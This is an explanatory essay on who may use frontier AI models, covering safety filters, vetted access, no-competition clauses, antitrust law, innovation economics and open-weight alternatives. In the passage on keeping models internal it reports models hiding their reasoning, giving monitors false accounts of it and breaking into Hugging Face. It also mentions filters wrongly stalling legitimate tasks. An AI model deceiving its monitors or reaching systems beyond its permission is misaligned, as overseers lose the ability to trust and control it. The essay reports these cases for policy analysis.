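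OpenAI has the same difficulty. It warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

A developer could instead allow questions on the subject and watch for suspicious accounts. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off a group whose behaviour had raised alarms. Monitoring can detect a pattern that no single request reveals, without blocking most biologists. But the developer may notice the pattern only after the model has given some help, and it has to keep records of what customers ask. Monitoring could therefore replace a filter only where no single answer could do much harm.

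### Trusted access for biology and cybersecurity

If a filter can't tell a vaccine researcher from someone posing as one, the developer can check the user's identity. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) describes an early use of this approach for frontier models. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI was preparing to offer a similar model to a few companies through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

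Anthropic now has two verification programmes. The cybersecurity programme admits people who do defensive work. As of September, it gave them older types of Claude model with looser filters, and Anthropic said it would soon add Mythos-class models. The life sciences programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives professionals Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development. It had enrolled its first participants by September.

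Vetting fits the evidence better than a filter alone, because it can give trained people the skilled help they need without offering it to everyone. But it helps only the people the developer admits. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organizations", although Anthropic said it was working with the government to add more partners in the US and abroad. A virologist in Brazil would therefore have had to wait, even with an excellent safety record.

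Export controls have excluded people by nationality before. According to DIGIT, the controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June had required it to keep foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos 5.

Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists shows how vetting can exclude independent researchers, although the plan is separate from trusted access and didn't lift the biology filter. Anthropic says the plan is open only to a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or someone equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution, who can then add the rest of the laboratory. If a verification programme worked the same way, a graduate student would depend on her professor to apply, and an amateur or a retired scientist might not be able to apply.

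Anthropic also told applicants for its rare-disease grants that projects affected by the biology filters "may be eligible for exemptions". That could help a small charity studying a neglected disease, but only if it wins a grant.

In its September announcement, Anthropic explained how to apply for access but did not say who would hear an appeal. Under the rules of its programme of free credits for scientists, which include a biosecurity assessment, all decisions are "final and binding". That is acceptable for a gift, but it would be much harsher as a rule for access to a tool that an applicant's competitors already use. Developers could give rejected applicants a reason and let an outside panel of scientists and security experts review disputed cases. The panel could examine sensitive evidence in private, so this need not reveal how to get past the checks.

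### The developer as judge

Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and they can change a filter faster than a legislature can change a law. Their commercial interests don't all favour restriction, since false alarms annoy paying customers. According to Axios, Anthropic loosened its filters in September after customers complained about refusals, while both it and OpenAI were preparing to go public. The filters on biology and cybersecurity are therefore less suspicious than the limit on AI development, which protects Anthropic from rivals. Commercial pressure may even make these filters too weak.

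Anthropic's own biology research creates a different conflict. The company said at launch that Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that it was investigating strong drug candidates for nine targets. Drug developers outside the company mostly had to use Opus. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its filters to favour this research. But a company shouldn't be the only judge of who else may use the best tool in a field where it also does research.

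The two companies also reached different decisions in August. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it needn't pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. These were different models, so both companies may have been right. Public bodies such as the AI Security Institute can test such judgements, which makes the companies more credible, but testing a model doesn't give the institute the power to overrule its developer.

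### Keeping the strongest models internal

In late 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating a much stricter restriction, which was to stop offering the most capable models to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, others thought researchers could fix the problem, and still others wanted to stop training new models.

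Developers already use models that outsiders can't. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed a model it called "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company had no plan to release it, but described it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains. A general policy of keeping the best models internal would go much further.

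Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers better than any filter, unless someone steals the weights. But many of the employees' fears were about the models themselves, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Researchers said that some models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Such a model can harm outsiders even if it has no customers. Mills points out that unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that had drawbacks. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

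Everyone else would lose much more than under trusted access, because no outside scientist could qualify to use the model. Some people favour a compromise in which companies keep the model but sell products based on it for science, mathematics and business. Outsiders would benefit from some of its work, as mathematicians did from the papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published, but the company would largely decide which problems the model worked on.

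Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. That could mean releasing a dangerous model to increase sales, or calling a model too dangerous to release while using it to get further ahead of competitors. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the second from real caution.

If a company can't control a model even in its own tests, it has a reason to stop using the model itself. To justify using a model that it withholds from the public, a developer has to show that the model is safe enough for its own staff but not for the public. This could be true of some models, since a company can supervise a few hundred trained employees more closely than millions of customers. But only the developer would benefit from using the model, so an outside inspector should have to confirm the developer's claim.

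## Whether exclusive control speeds or slows innovation

Developers also defend their restrictions on commercial grounds. A frontier model is expensive to build, and they argue that nobody would fund the next one if rivals could copy it immediately. Economists have long studied the same problem with patents. An exclusive right encourages invention, but it then raises the cost of follow-on innovation, or new work that builds on an earlier discovery or tool.

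### Rewarding one invention without blocking the next

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why markets produce too little knowledge. One person's use of a discovery doesn't leave less of it for others, so people make the most use of it when it is free, but then the discoverer earns nothing. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because a buyer can't tell what a secret is worth until she hears it, and by then she no longer needs to pay.

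An API largely solves the selling problem, because a customer can try a model on a few dollars' worth of questions while the weights stay in the developer's data centre. Arrow's point about price still applies to the weights, because the developer could make another copy for almost nothing.

Suzanne Scotchmer's 1991 article *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* deals with inventions that make other inventions possible. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a research tool that earns only $80 million by itself. A second company could spend $30 million turning it into a product that earns $60 million. Together the projects make a profit of $10 million, but the toolmaker loses money unless it gets at least $20 million from the product. The second company can pay up to $30 million without losing money, so a licence fee of $25 million would leave each company $5 million ahead.

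In later work, Scotchmer and Jerry Green showed that it matters when the companies negotiate. If the second company has already spent its $30 million, the toolmaker can demand a fee of $40 million. The company would lose $10 million by paying, which is still better than abandoning the product and losing all $30 million. A company that expects this demand won't start developing the product.

A published API price works like a licence agreed in advance, and most customers keep what they earn from their products. But the developer can raise the price or end the service after a customer has built a business around the model. A no-competition clause is harsher, because customers cannot pay for permission to build a competing product unless the developer makes an exception.

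In 1998 the legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned of an "anticommons" in biomedical research. In an anticommons, many owners can each block the use of a resource, so people use it too little, the reverse of Hardin's overgrazed pasture. If a researcher needs licenses from ten patent owners, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is about 35%.

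This describes today's restrictions on models poorly, since a company that wants to build on a model usually needs permission only from its developer and can try another developer if refused. It would better describe a rule requiring developers to get permission from every author whose writing they train on.

### How long a lead a developer needs

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month, after running costs, until rivals match it and competition eliminates the profit. The developer breaks even after five months. Successful models also have to cover the cost of failed training runs, so if half of the runs fail, each success has to recover $2 billion.

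| Lead over rivals | Earnings | Profit or loss if every run succeeds | Profit or loss if half the runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $600 million | Loss of $400 million | Loss of $1.4 billion |
| Five months | $1 billion | Breaks even | Loss of $1 billion |
| Nine months | $1.8 billion | Profit of $800 million | Loss of $200 million |

A developer that expected a lead of only three months would therefore not train the model. But this pessimistically assumes that profits vanish once rivals catch up. If the developer still earned $50 million a month after that, through customers' habits and its other products, it would recover the cost of a successful run after eleven months, even with a three-month lead.

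The example supports some protection, but restrictions differ in how much lead time they add. Withholding the weights adds the most, because otherwise another company could offer the same model within days. A ban on distillation adds some if it slows imitators. A clause against building competing applications adds none, since a company that builds a legal research service on Claude hasn't matched Claude. The clause instead protects Anthropic's income from its own applications. Filters on biology and exclusions by country turn away paying customers, so they need a justification other than recovering investment.

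Protection can also last longer than the investment requires. If every run succeeds, a developer with a nine-month lead has already made $800 million, and three more months would bring in another $600 million. That money could help pay for the next model, but customers would pay high prices for longer, and follow-on innovators would have to wait.

Patent law limits exclusive control. An inventor has to publish how the invention works, and the patent usually expires 20 years after the application. A trade secret can last indefinitely. Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, but Anthropic's contract with businesses forbids customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" or to help anyone else do so, according to ConductAtlas. Rivals may end a model's commercial lead within months by training equally good models, but the developer can keep the weights and methods secret even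 after the model has stopped earning money.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, though most of the net loss was an accounting charge on notes that holders can convert into shares. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, falls due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

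Anthropic needs a large income to cover these costs, but its losses don't show that it needs tighter restrictions. It mainly blamed the operating loss on computing power bought at short notice, and Nolan notes that the quarter's costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests that competition already limits what it can charge. Its spending commitments reflect how fast it wants to grow, and if a large enough budget justified any restriction, a company could justify restricting its customers simply by spending more.

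### Celera's genes

The theory doesn't predict how much exclusivity reduces follow-on innovation. Economists have measured this in a few cases where someone gained or lost control of a research resource for reasons that had little to do with its value.

The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, finished a draft in 2001 that included 1,682 genes the public project hadn't yet sequenced. Anyone could view Celera's data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Celera's control of each gene ended when the public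 project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes first read in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. These gaps overstate the effect, because the public project had started with genes of known medical importance. Heidi Williams therefore adjusted for earlier research on each gene. She followed the same genes over time and found that papers about them increased as soon as Celera lost control. She also compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003, since nothing about the genes seemed to predict their release year. Scientists soon published at the same rate on both groups, but knowledge of the genes released later stayed about a year behind.

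She estimated the overall loss of research and products at 20 to 30%. She argued that a different reward might have worked better, such as a public body paying Celera a lump sum to release the genes. She didn't claim that the world would have been better off without Celera, since its entry may have sped up the public project.

This is the closest precedent for the terms of an AI service, because Celera also used contracts to control what people did with data they could already see. But Celera's users could read the whole sequence of a gene, while a customer who rents a model can't inspect its weights and so can't learn from the model as a biologist learned from the data. Celera was stricter about commercial use, requiring a separate negotiation each time, whereas AI developers let most customers sell what they make on standard terms. The 20 to 30% loss is therefore more relevant to the people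 whom AI developers forbid to build than to ordinary customers.

Patents on genes seem to have done much less harm. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) linked the gene sequences in US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Simply comparing patented genes with others would be misleading, because the patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them. The study therefore compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, and also made use of the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. Both methods suggested that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on innovation.

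One possible reason for the difference is that a patent makes the invention public and many academics may use it without a licence, whereas Celera's users had to accept its terms before they saw anything. AI developers are more like Celera, since they can require every customer to accept a contract and close the account of anyone who breaks it. But the gene patents are a good reason not to assume that exclusive rights always slow research.

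### Engineered mice and the Bell patents

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) examined what happened when a research tool became easier to get. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics needed costly licences and had to report their progress every year. DuPont also claimed rights over later discoveries, according to a 2009 version of the paper. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that ended these conditions for academics. A laboratory could then get a mouse by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

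The agreements didn't cover mice made by other methods, so those mice served as a comparison group. Later users of a new strain cite the scientific paper on it, and the study tracked citations to the papers on 2,171 mice. Heidi Williams reports that an earlier version of the study found a 20 to 40% increase in citations for the affected mice. Most of the new citations came from researchers and institutions that hadn't used that mouse before. The citing papers also took research in new directions, as measured by keywords that nobody had previously linked to the mouse.

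The final version also reports that scientists went on creating new engineered mice at least as fast as before, contrary to the usual worry about incentives. This finding carries over least well to AI. A geneticist can gain a reputation by creating a mouse and publishing a paper about it, but a reputation won't pay for a billion-dollar training run. The rise in unexpected research is more relevant, especially for scientists who want to study or adapt models. A university that received a mouse could breed and alter it, whereas one with an API account can only send queries and, at most, use whatever customisation the developer offers. Cheap academic access to an API would therefore probably bring in newcomers but do less for research on the model itself.

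The study of Bell covers more fields. In 1956 Bell, the American telephone monopoly, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. The agreement applied to 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of those in force in the United States, including many that had nothing to do with telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) matched Bell's patents with similar ones held by others and compared how often later patents cited each group.

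In the first five years, other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by about 1,000, or 17%. Watzinger and colleagues attribute more than two-thirds of the increase to individual inventors and to young and small companies. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip company Intel, believed the antitrust case had let the American semiconductor industry get started.

Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications, the industry the government had been trying to open to competition. Bell's local telephone companies bought equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use Bell's patents for free but had nobody to sell to. In other industries, the settlement kept Bell out of the market, so inventors who used its patents there didn't have to compete with it.

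This matters for AI developers because they increasingly sell applications as well as models. A hospital that uses Claude to sort its records is like the companies that used Bell's patents outside telecommunications. A company that sells a Claude-based competitor to Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, is more like a maker of rival telephones. Removing the no-competition clause might not help that company much if Anthropic could still charge it more, slow its service or give Claude Code new features first.

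The settlement is weaker evidence about publishing model weights. Bell's patents were already public, so inventors knew how the technology worked and lacked only permission to use it. Publishing a model's weights would give people something they had never had, and might increase follow-on innovation by more than the 17% seen after the settlement. But the settlement covered research that Bell had already paid for without expecting to lose control of it. If developers expected to lose control of each new model as soon as they finished it, they might never build some of those models, and the increase in citations to Bell's old patents can't show how many.

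### Ng's comparison with Microsoft and Google

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google research team that later helped publish the Transformer paper, objected when Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building AI models. He asked people to imagine that Microsoft "barred anyone from using their tools to build competitive software", or that Google forbade people to use its search engine to work on a rival. The comparison supports his objection if such rules would be abnormal for ordinary software.

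People are mostly free to use general-purpose tools to build products that compete with the toolmaker's. A programmer can write a word processor on a Windows computer without Microsoft's permission. Microsoft has also published the code of its editor, Visual Studio Code, under a licence that allows competition. Cursor, a programming assistant built from that code, competes with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot.

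Some providers of online business software, however, do forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Salesforce, which sells customer databases, has long done so in its standard agreement. Google's terms for developers who use its maps forbid them to recreate Google's products. Google search is also closer to Ng's imaginary case than he suggests, because Google's general ban on training models on AI-generated content appears to cover the summaries above its search results.

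No-competition clauses are common in hosted software, so Anthropic's is not unusual. But they usually do less harm in other hosted software than in frontier models. Few people need Salesforce's database to design another database, while a frontier model can help with nearly every step of building software, including steps unrelated to copying the model. The clause also covers more products whenever the developer enters a new business. A company that built a legal service on Claude in 2024 might not have competed with anything Anthropic sold, but in February 2026 Anthropic released its own tools for legal work. On this point, Ng is right that the clause makes a model risky to build on.

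### When a no-competition clause could break competition law

Anthropic has enforced its clause against several companies. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a programming start-up, when OpenAI was about to buy it in April 2025. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI, which had used Claude for comparison while testing GPT-5. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

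American law generally lets a company choose its customers. Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, someone challenging a refusal to sell would have to show that the developer had monopoly power, or came dangerously close to it, and used the refusal to gain or keep that power. Even then, the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in Verizon v. Trinko makes such cases hard to win. The main exception comes from a 1985 case in which a ski company stopped selling a joint pass with its smaller rival, although the pass had been profitable. Windsurf's position was a little like the rival's, because Anthropic stopped sales it had been willing to make, but Windsurf could switch to another model.

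Monopoly power would be difficult to prove. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic received 40% of business spending on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but even if its figures are right, no developer has the share well above half that American courts usually look for.

Section 1 of the same act covers agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a no-competition clause is part of an agreement. A court would weigh the clause's harm to competition against its benefits. The developer could argue that it would not sell to potential rivals without the clause, and that customers can still build a competing product with other tools. The second argument gets weaker if every good alternative comes with the same clause. Even then, three companies that each choose similar terms don't break the law, though they might if they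 agreed with each other to impose them.

A lawsuit from September 2026 depends on this difference between acting alone and acting together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers accused the companies of agreeing to slow down AI development, which they say reduced the value of their subscriptions. The subscribers don't object to any company slowing down on its own. The case doesn't concern no-competition clauses, and no court or competition authority is known to have ruled against one in an AI contract.

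European Union law gives a customer somewhat better chances. It forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and regulators can find dominance at a lower market share than American courts usually require for a monopoly, though rarely below 40%. Refusing to supply a rival used to count as abuse mainly when the product was indispensable to the rival. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed that requirement in a case about Google's refusal to make its system for car displays work with another company's charging app. If a dominant company has opened a platform to outside developers, refusing one of them access can be an abuse even if the platform isn't indispensable.

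An API that a developer advertises to other businesses looks a lot like such a platform. A developer found to be dominant would then need an objective reason for refusing a rival access. The court accepted that protecting a platform's security could be one. A cybersecurity filter would therefore probably be lawful, while a clause that only protects sales would be more likely to be found unlawful. EU law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits outweigh the harm and customers get a fair share of those benefits.

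*AI Neutrality* (2026), a proposal from Vanderbilt University, would bar providers of the underlying models from unreasonably discriminating in price, speed or quality between similar users, without requiring proof that the provider is dominant. The provider's own products would count as users, so Anthropic would have to justify giving Claude Code better service than Cursor, or using Fable 5 for AI research while limiting an equally careful laboratory's use of it. Deciding which users are similar would be difficult, because a bank and a rival laboratory may send the same requests, but only the laboratory might use the answers to catch up with the developer. Brookings supports a rule of this kind but thinks it would take a new law, which Congress is unlikely to pass.

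### What customers gain from a restricted model

The strict conditions haven't kept customers away. People and businesses paid Anthropic $17 billion in one quarter, and presumably most of them expected the models to be worth more to them than the price. Some may have been experimenting or afraid of falling behind, so revenue is only a rough measure of the value they received. But a small company that rents a model for a few hundred dollars a month can use something it could never have built.

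Early access is also worth a lot. Celera's subscribers knew the genes would be free within two years but paid anyway because, as Celera's founder Craig Venter put it, they "didn't want to wait for it". Someone choosing between a restricted model now and an unrestricted one next year might reasonably take the restricted one, depending on how far open-weight models lag behind.

Customers have even built products that compete with their supplier's. By early 2026 Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code had roughly equal shares of the market for AI programming tools, according to Brookings, although Cursor had relied largely on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's contract arguably let it cut Cursor off at any time, and this uncertainty is a drawback for developers. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that developers fear Anthropic might restrict even basic features to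 keep the best technology for its own products.

These gains are a good argument for letting developers charge for access and keep their weights private for a while, because without income they might not offer the models at all. They are a much weaker argument for the no-competition clause, since Anthropic evidently found it worthwhile to keep selling to Cursor after Cursor became a rival.

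## Whether open-weight models leave people enough access

Closed developers can argue that their restrictions do little harm when people have a good alternative. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as Claude, Anthropic excludes people only from its own product, and they still have something close to Locke's "enough, and as good".

The defence that open-weight models leave people enough access depends on how far those models lag behind closed ones, what their licences allow and who can afford to run them. It also depends on whether open-weight models would stay close behind if their developers could no longer learn from closed models.

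### How far open-weight models lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

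Other measures give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, a page of short findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models on hacking and found them four to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separated tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

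| Measure | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model that day | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

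Some of the difference comes from when the lag is measured, because it grows each day until someone releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

The choice of tests probably matters more. If a developer trains on public test questions, even by accident, its model's score rises more than its ability does. That may be why open models look closer to closed models on public tests, although closed developers can do the same.

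A developer of open-weight models may also choose to let them lag in a dangerous field. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing it, according to PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Moonshot's choice can't explain Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure, which comes from a different model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. In a table that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5.2 by 77.9 to 75.2 on one public programming test. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, however, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and the best open model, Ergo, scored 20.5. GPT-5.5, a closed model from April, scored 7.3, so by that comparison Ergo was at most about seven months behind. It still scored less than a third as high as Fable 5.2 because closed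 models had improved so much in those months.

### Who a lag of a few months hurts

On Raschka's measure, the best open model in December was as good as the best model on sale in early September. That lag of a few months makes almost no difference to a student revising organic chemistry, because the material hasn't changed in that time.

Whether open-weight models give a start-up enough access depends on its product. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost as little as one-fiftieth as much as frontier models. A company that sorts invoices can therefore manage well with an open model, but one that sells an assistant for day-long programming jobs would probably lose customers to a rival that uses Fable 5.2.

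A no-competition clause is also most likely to affect that second company, since Anthropic sells a programming assistant itself. The clause therefore most restricts the customers for whom open models are the worst substitute.

A safety researcher may prefer an open model because she can examine its weights and retrain it. The AI Security Institute says some of its safety research requires access to weights. But if she wants to know whether the newest closed model hides its reasoning, she can't find out by studying an open model like K3.1 Pro. By the time an open model can do the same things, the closed one may have been in use for months.

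Open models may always lag behind the best closed ones, even if the lag is short. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. People who rely on open models still get the new abilities eventually, so they are at a lasting disadvantage only where being first matters, as when two laboratories race to publish the same result.

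### What the licences allow

In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) explains that DeepSeek releases its open weights under the MIT licence, while Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0. These permissive licences let people use, change and sell a model if they keep the copyright notice, so a start-up may use one of these models to compete directly with the company that developed it.

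Other developers write their own terms. Meta requires products based on Llama 4 to display the words "Built with Llama". Google reserved the right to remotely restrict use of its first three generations of Gemma models, but released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these conditions.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, the model from which it developed K3.1 Pro, contains the condition most likely to affect ordinary users. The clause, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

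A hospital that runs K3 on its own machines for its own doctors doesn't need such an agreement. A hospital without suitable machines has to rent K3 from a host, and Moonshot has a say in which large hosts may offer it. When the weights came out, seven companies were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, but most charged the same price as Moonshot, so customers had little choice of price.

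Licences can also get stricter from one model to the next. A year earlier, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 only required very large businesses to display the model's name.

### Weights without data or code

Lambert calls a model "open source" only if its developer releases the training data and code as well as the weights. By that standard, most open-weight models aren't open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. People who download such a model can run and alter it but can't repeat the training.

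In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accept that openness can make AI easier to study, reuse and extend. They argue that it doesn't by itself reduce the dominance of the largest companies, which control most of the computing power, data and skilled labour needed to build large models. On this view, downloading a model's weights doesn't give people the means to build the next one.

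Ai2, an American non-profit institute, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its weights, data and code. If a researcher finds that the model gives bad medical advice, she can search the training text for the source, remove it, retrain the model and see whether the advice improves. Nobody outside Moonshot can do that with K3.1 Pro. But the open models that people can study most fully are currently not the most capable ones. The largest version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, about a ninetieth as many as K3.1 Pro, and isn't close to the frontier.

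### Who can afford to run them

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion weights. Even if each takes up only half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. If a suitable chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs $25,000, just loading the model would take 18 chips, or $450,000. Moonshot sells the same model's output at $10 per million tokens, so the buyer would have to generate 45 billion tokens before the chips were cheaper than the API, even if electricity and staff were free. Retraining all the weights would require several times as much memory.

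Much smaller models have become surprisingly good. Willison (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion weights, was only one point behind GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, on the Artificial Analysis index. Compressed in the same way, Qwen takes up about 14 gigabytes, so it fits on a good gaming computer. But models that run on limited hardware still perform considerably worse than the best ones. Mozilla found in September that the best model for a single graphics chip was 23 points below the top of the index, and the best for a single server was ten points below.

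Running a model also takes skill. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% of developers named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 24% named maintenance. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

Most people will therefore rent an open model rather than run it. That still gives them some protection, because if one host raises its prices or closes their account, another may offer the same model. But switching hosts isn't always easy. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), reports that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips and that it is unclear how easily customers can run it elsewhere at first.

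### Whether open models would keep up on their own

US agencies have accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. If distillation contributed much to K3.1 Pro, stopping it would widen the gap.

Nobody has measured by how much. There is one hint: Amazon isn't among the accused companies, and its model Ergo is about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro. But the two companies differ in many other ways, and Amazon may just be newer to this kind of model. Ergo may also have learned from closed models' answers, since so many of them are now on the public web.

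This uncertainty is awkward for Anthropic. If it cites Chinese open-weight models as proof that people have an alternative and also says their makers distilled Claude, it has to accept that enforcing its terms might make those models worse. The defence is safe only if open developers could stay close to closed models through their own research, which closed developers make harder when they stop publishing their methods.

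The supply of open models also depends on what suits a few companies. In August 2025 Meta suggested it might keep its strongest future models closed, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). By October 2026 Meta had published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The article favours openness but concedes that frontier models are so expensive that companies may not keep sharing them without a direct return. If companies stopped, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind newer models each month.

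### The case for release and the case for caution

AI Frontiers argues that openness makes AI more trustworthy and more useful. Outsiders can test a model for hidden faults before they rely on it. Specialists can adapt it to their own work, and by August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen. A clinic can run the model without sending patients' records to anyone. The AI Security Institute adds that the original developer can't change or retire a model that people have downloaded.

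The same institute explains that, in exchange, the developer gives up the ability to monitor use, ban a customer, improve the filters or take the model back. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still does so after release, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. Some models refuse few such requests to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

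AI Frontiers replies that many others besides a model's developer can prevent harm. Software companies can fix vulnerabilities and laboratory suppliers can check their customers, whichever model a criminal uses. It would let governments require outside testing before release, but restrict a model only on good evidence of danger. This is the best part of its case, but its 2025 claim that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages" is no longer true of hacking, as GPT-6.2 Astra's test results show.

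Supporters of caution can also reasonably reply that a developer can wait before releasing a model's weights. The AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems. A six-month delay would do the chemistry student very little harm. Delay helps less in biology, where defences such as vaccines can take far longer to develop than a software patch.

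Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, but when Moonshot tried this, K3.1 Pro's score on the company's own test of exploiting vulnerabilities fell only from 90.5% to 81.0%.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The newsletter Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore went too far in June when it concluded that there is no longer much point in arguing over who may use Anthropic's best hacking model.

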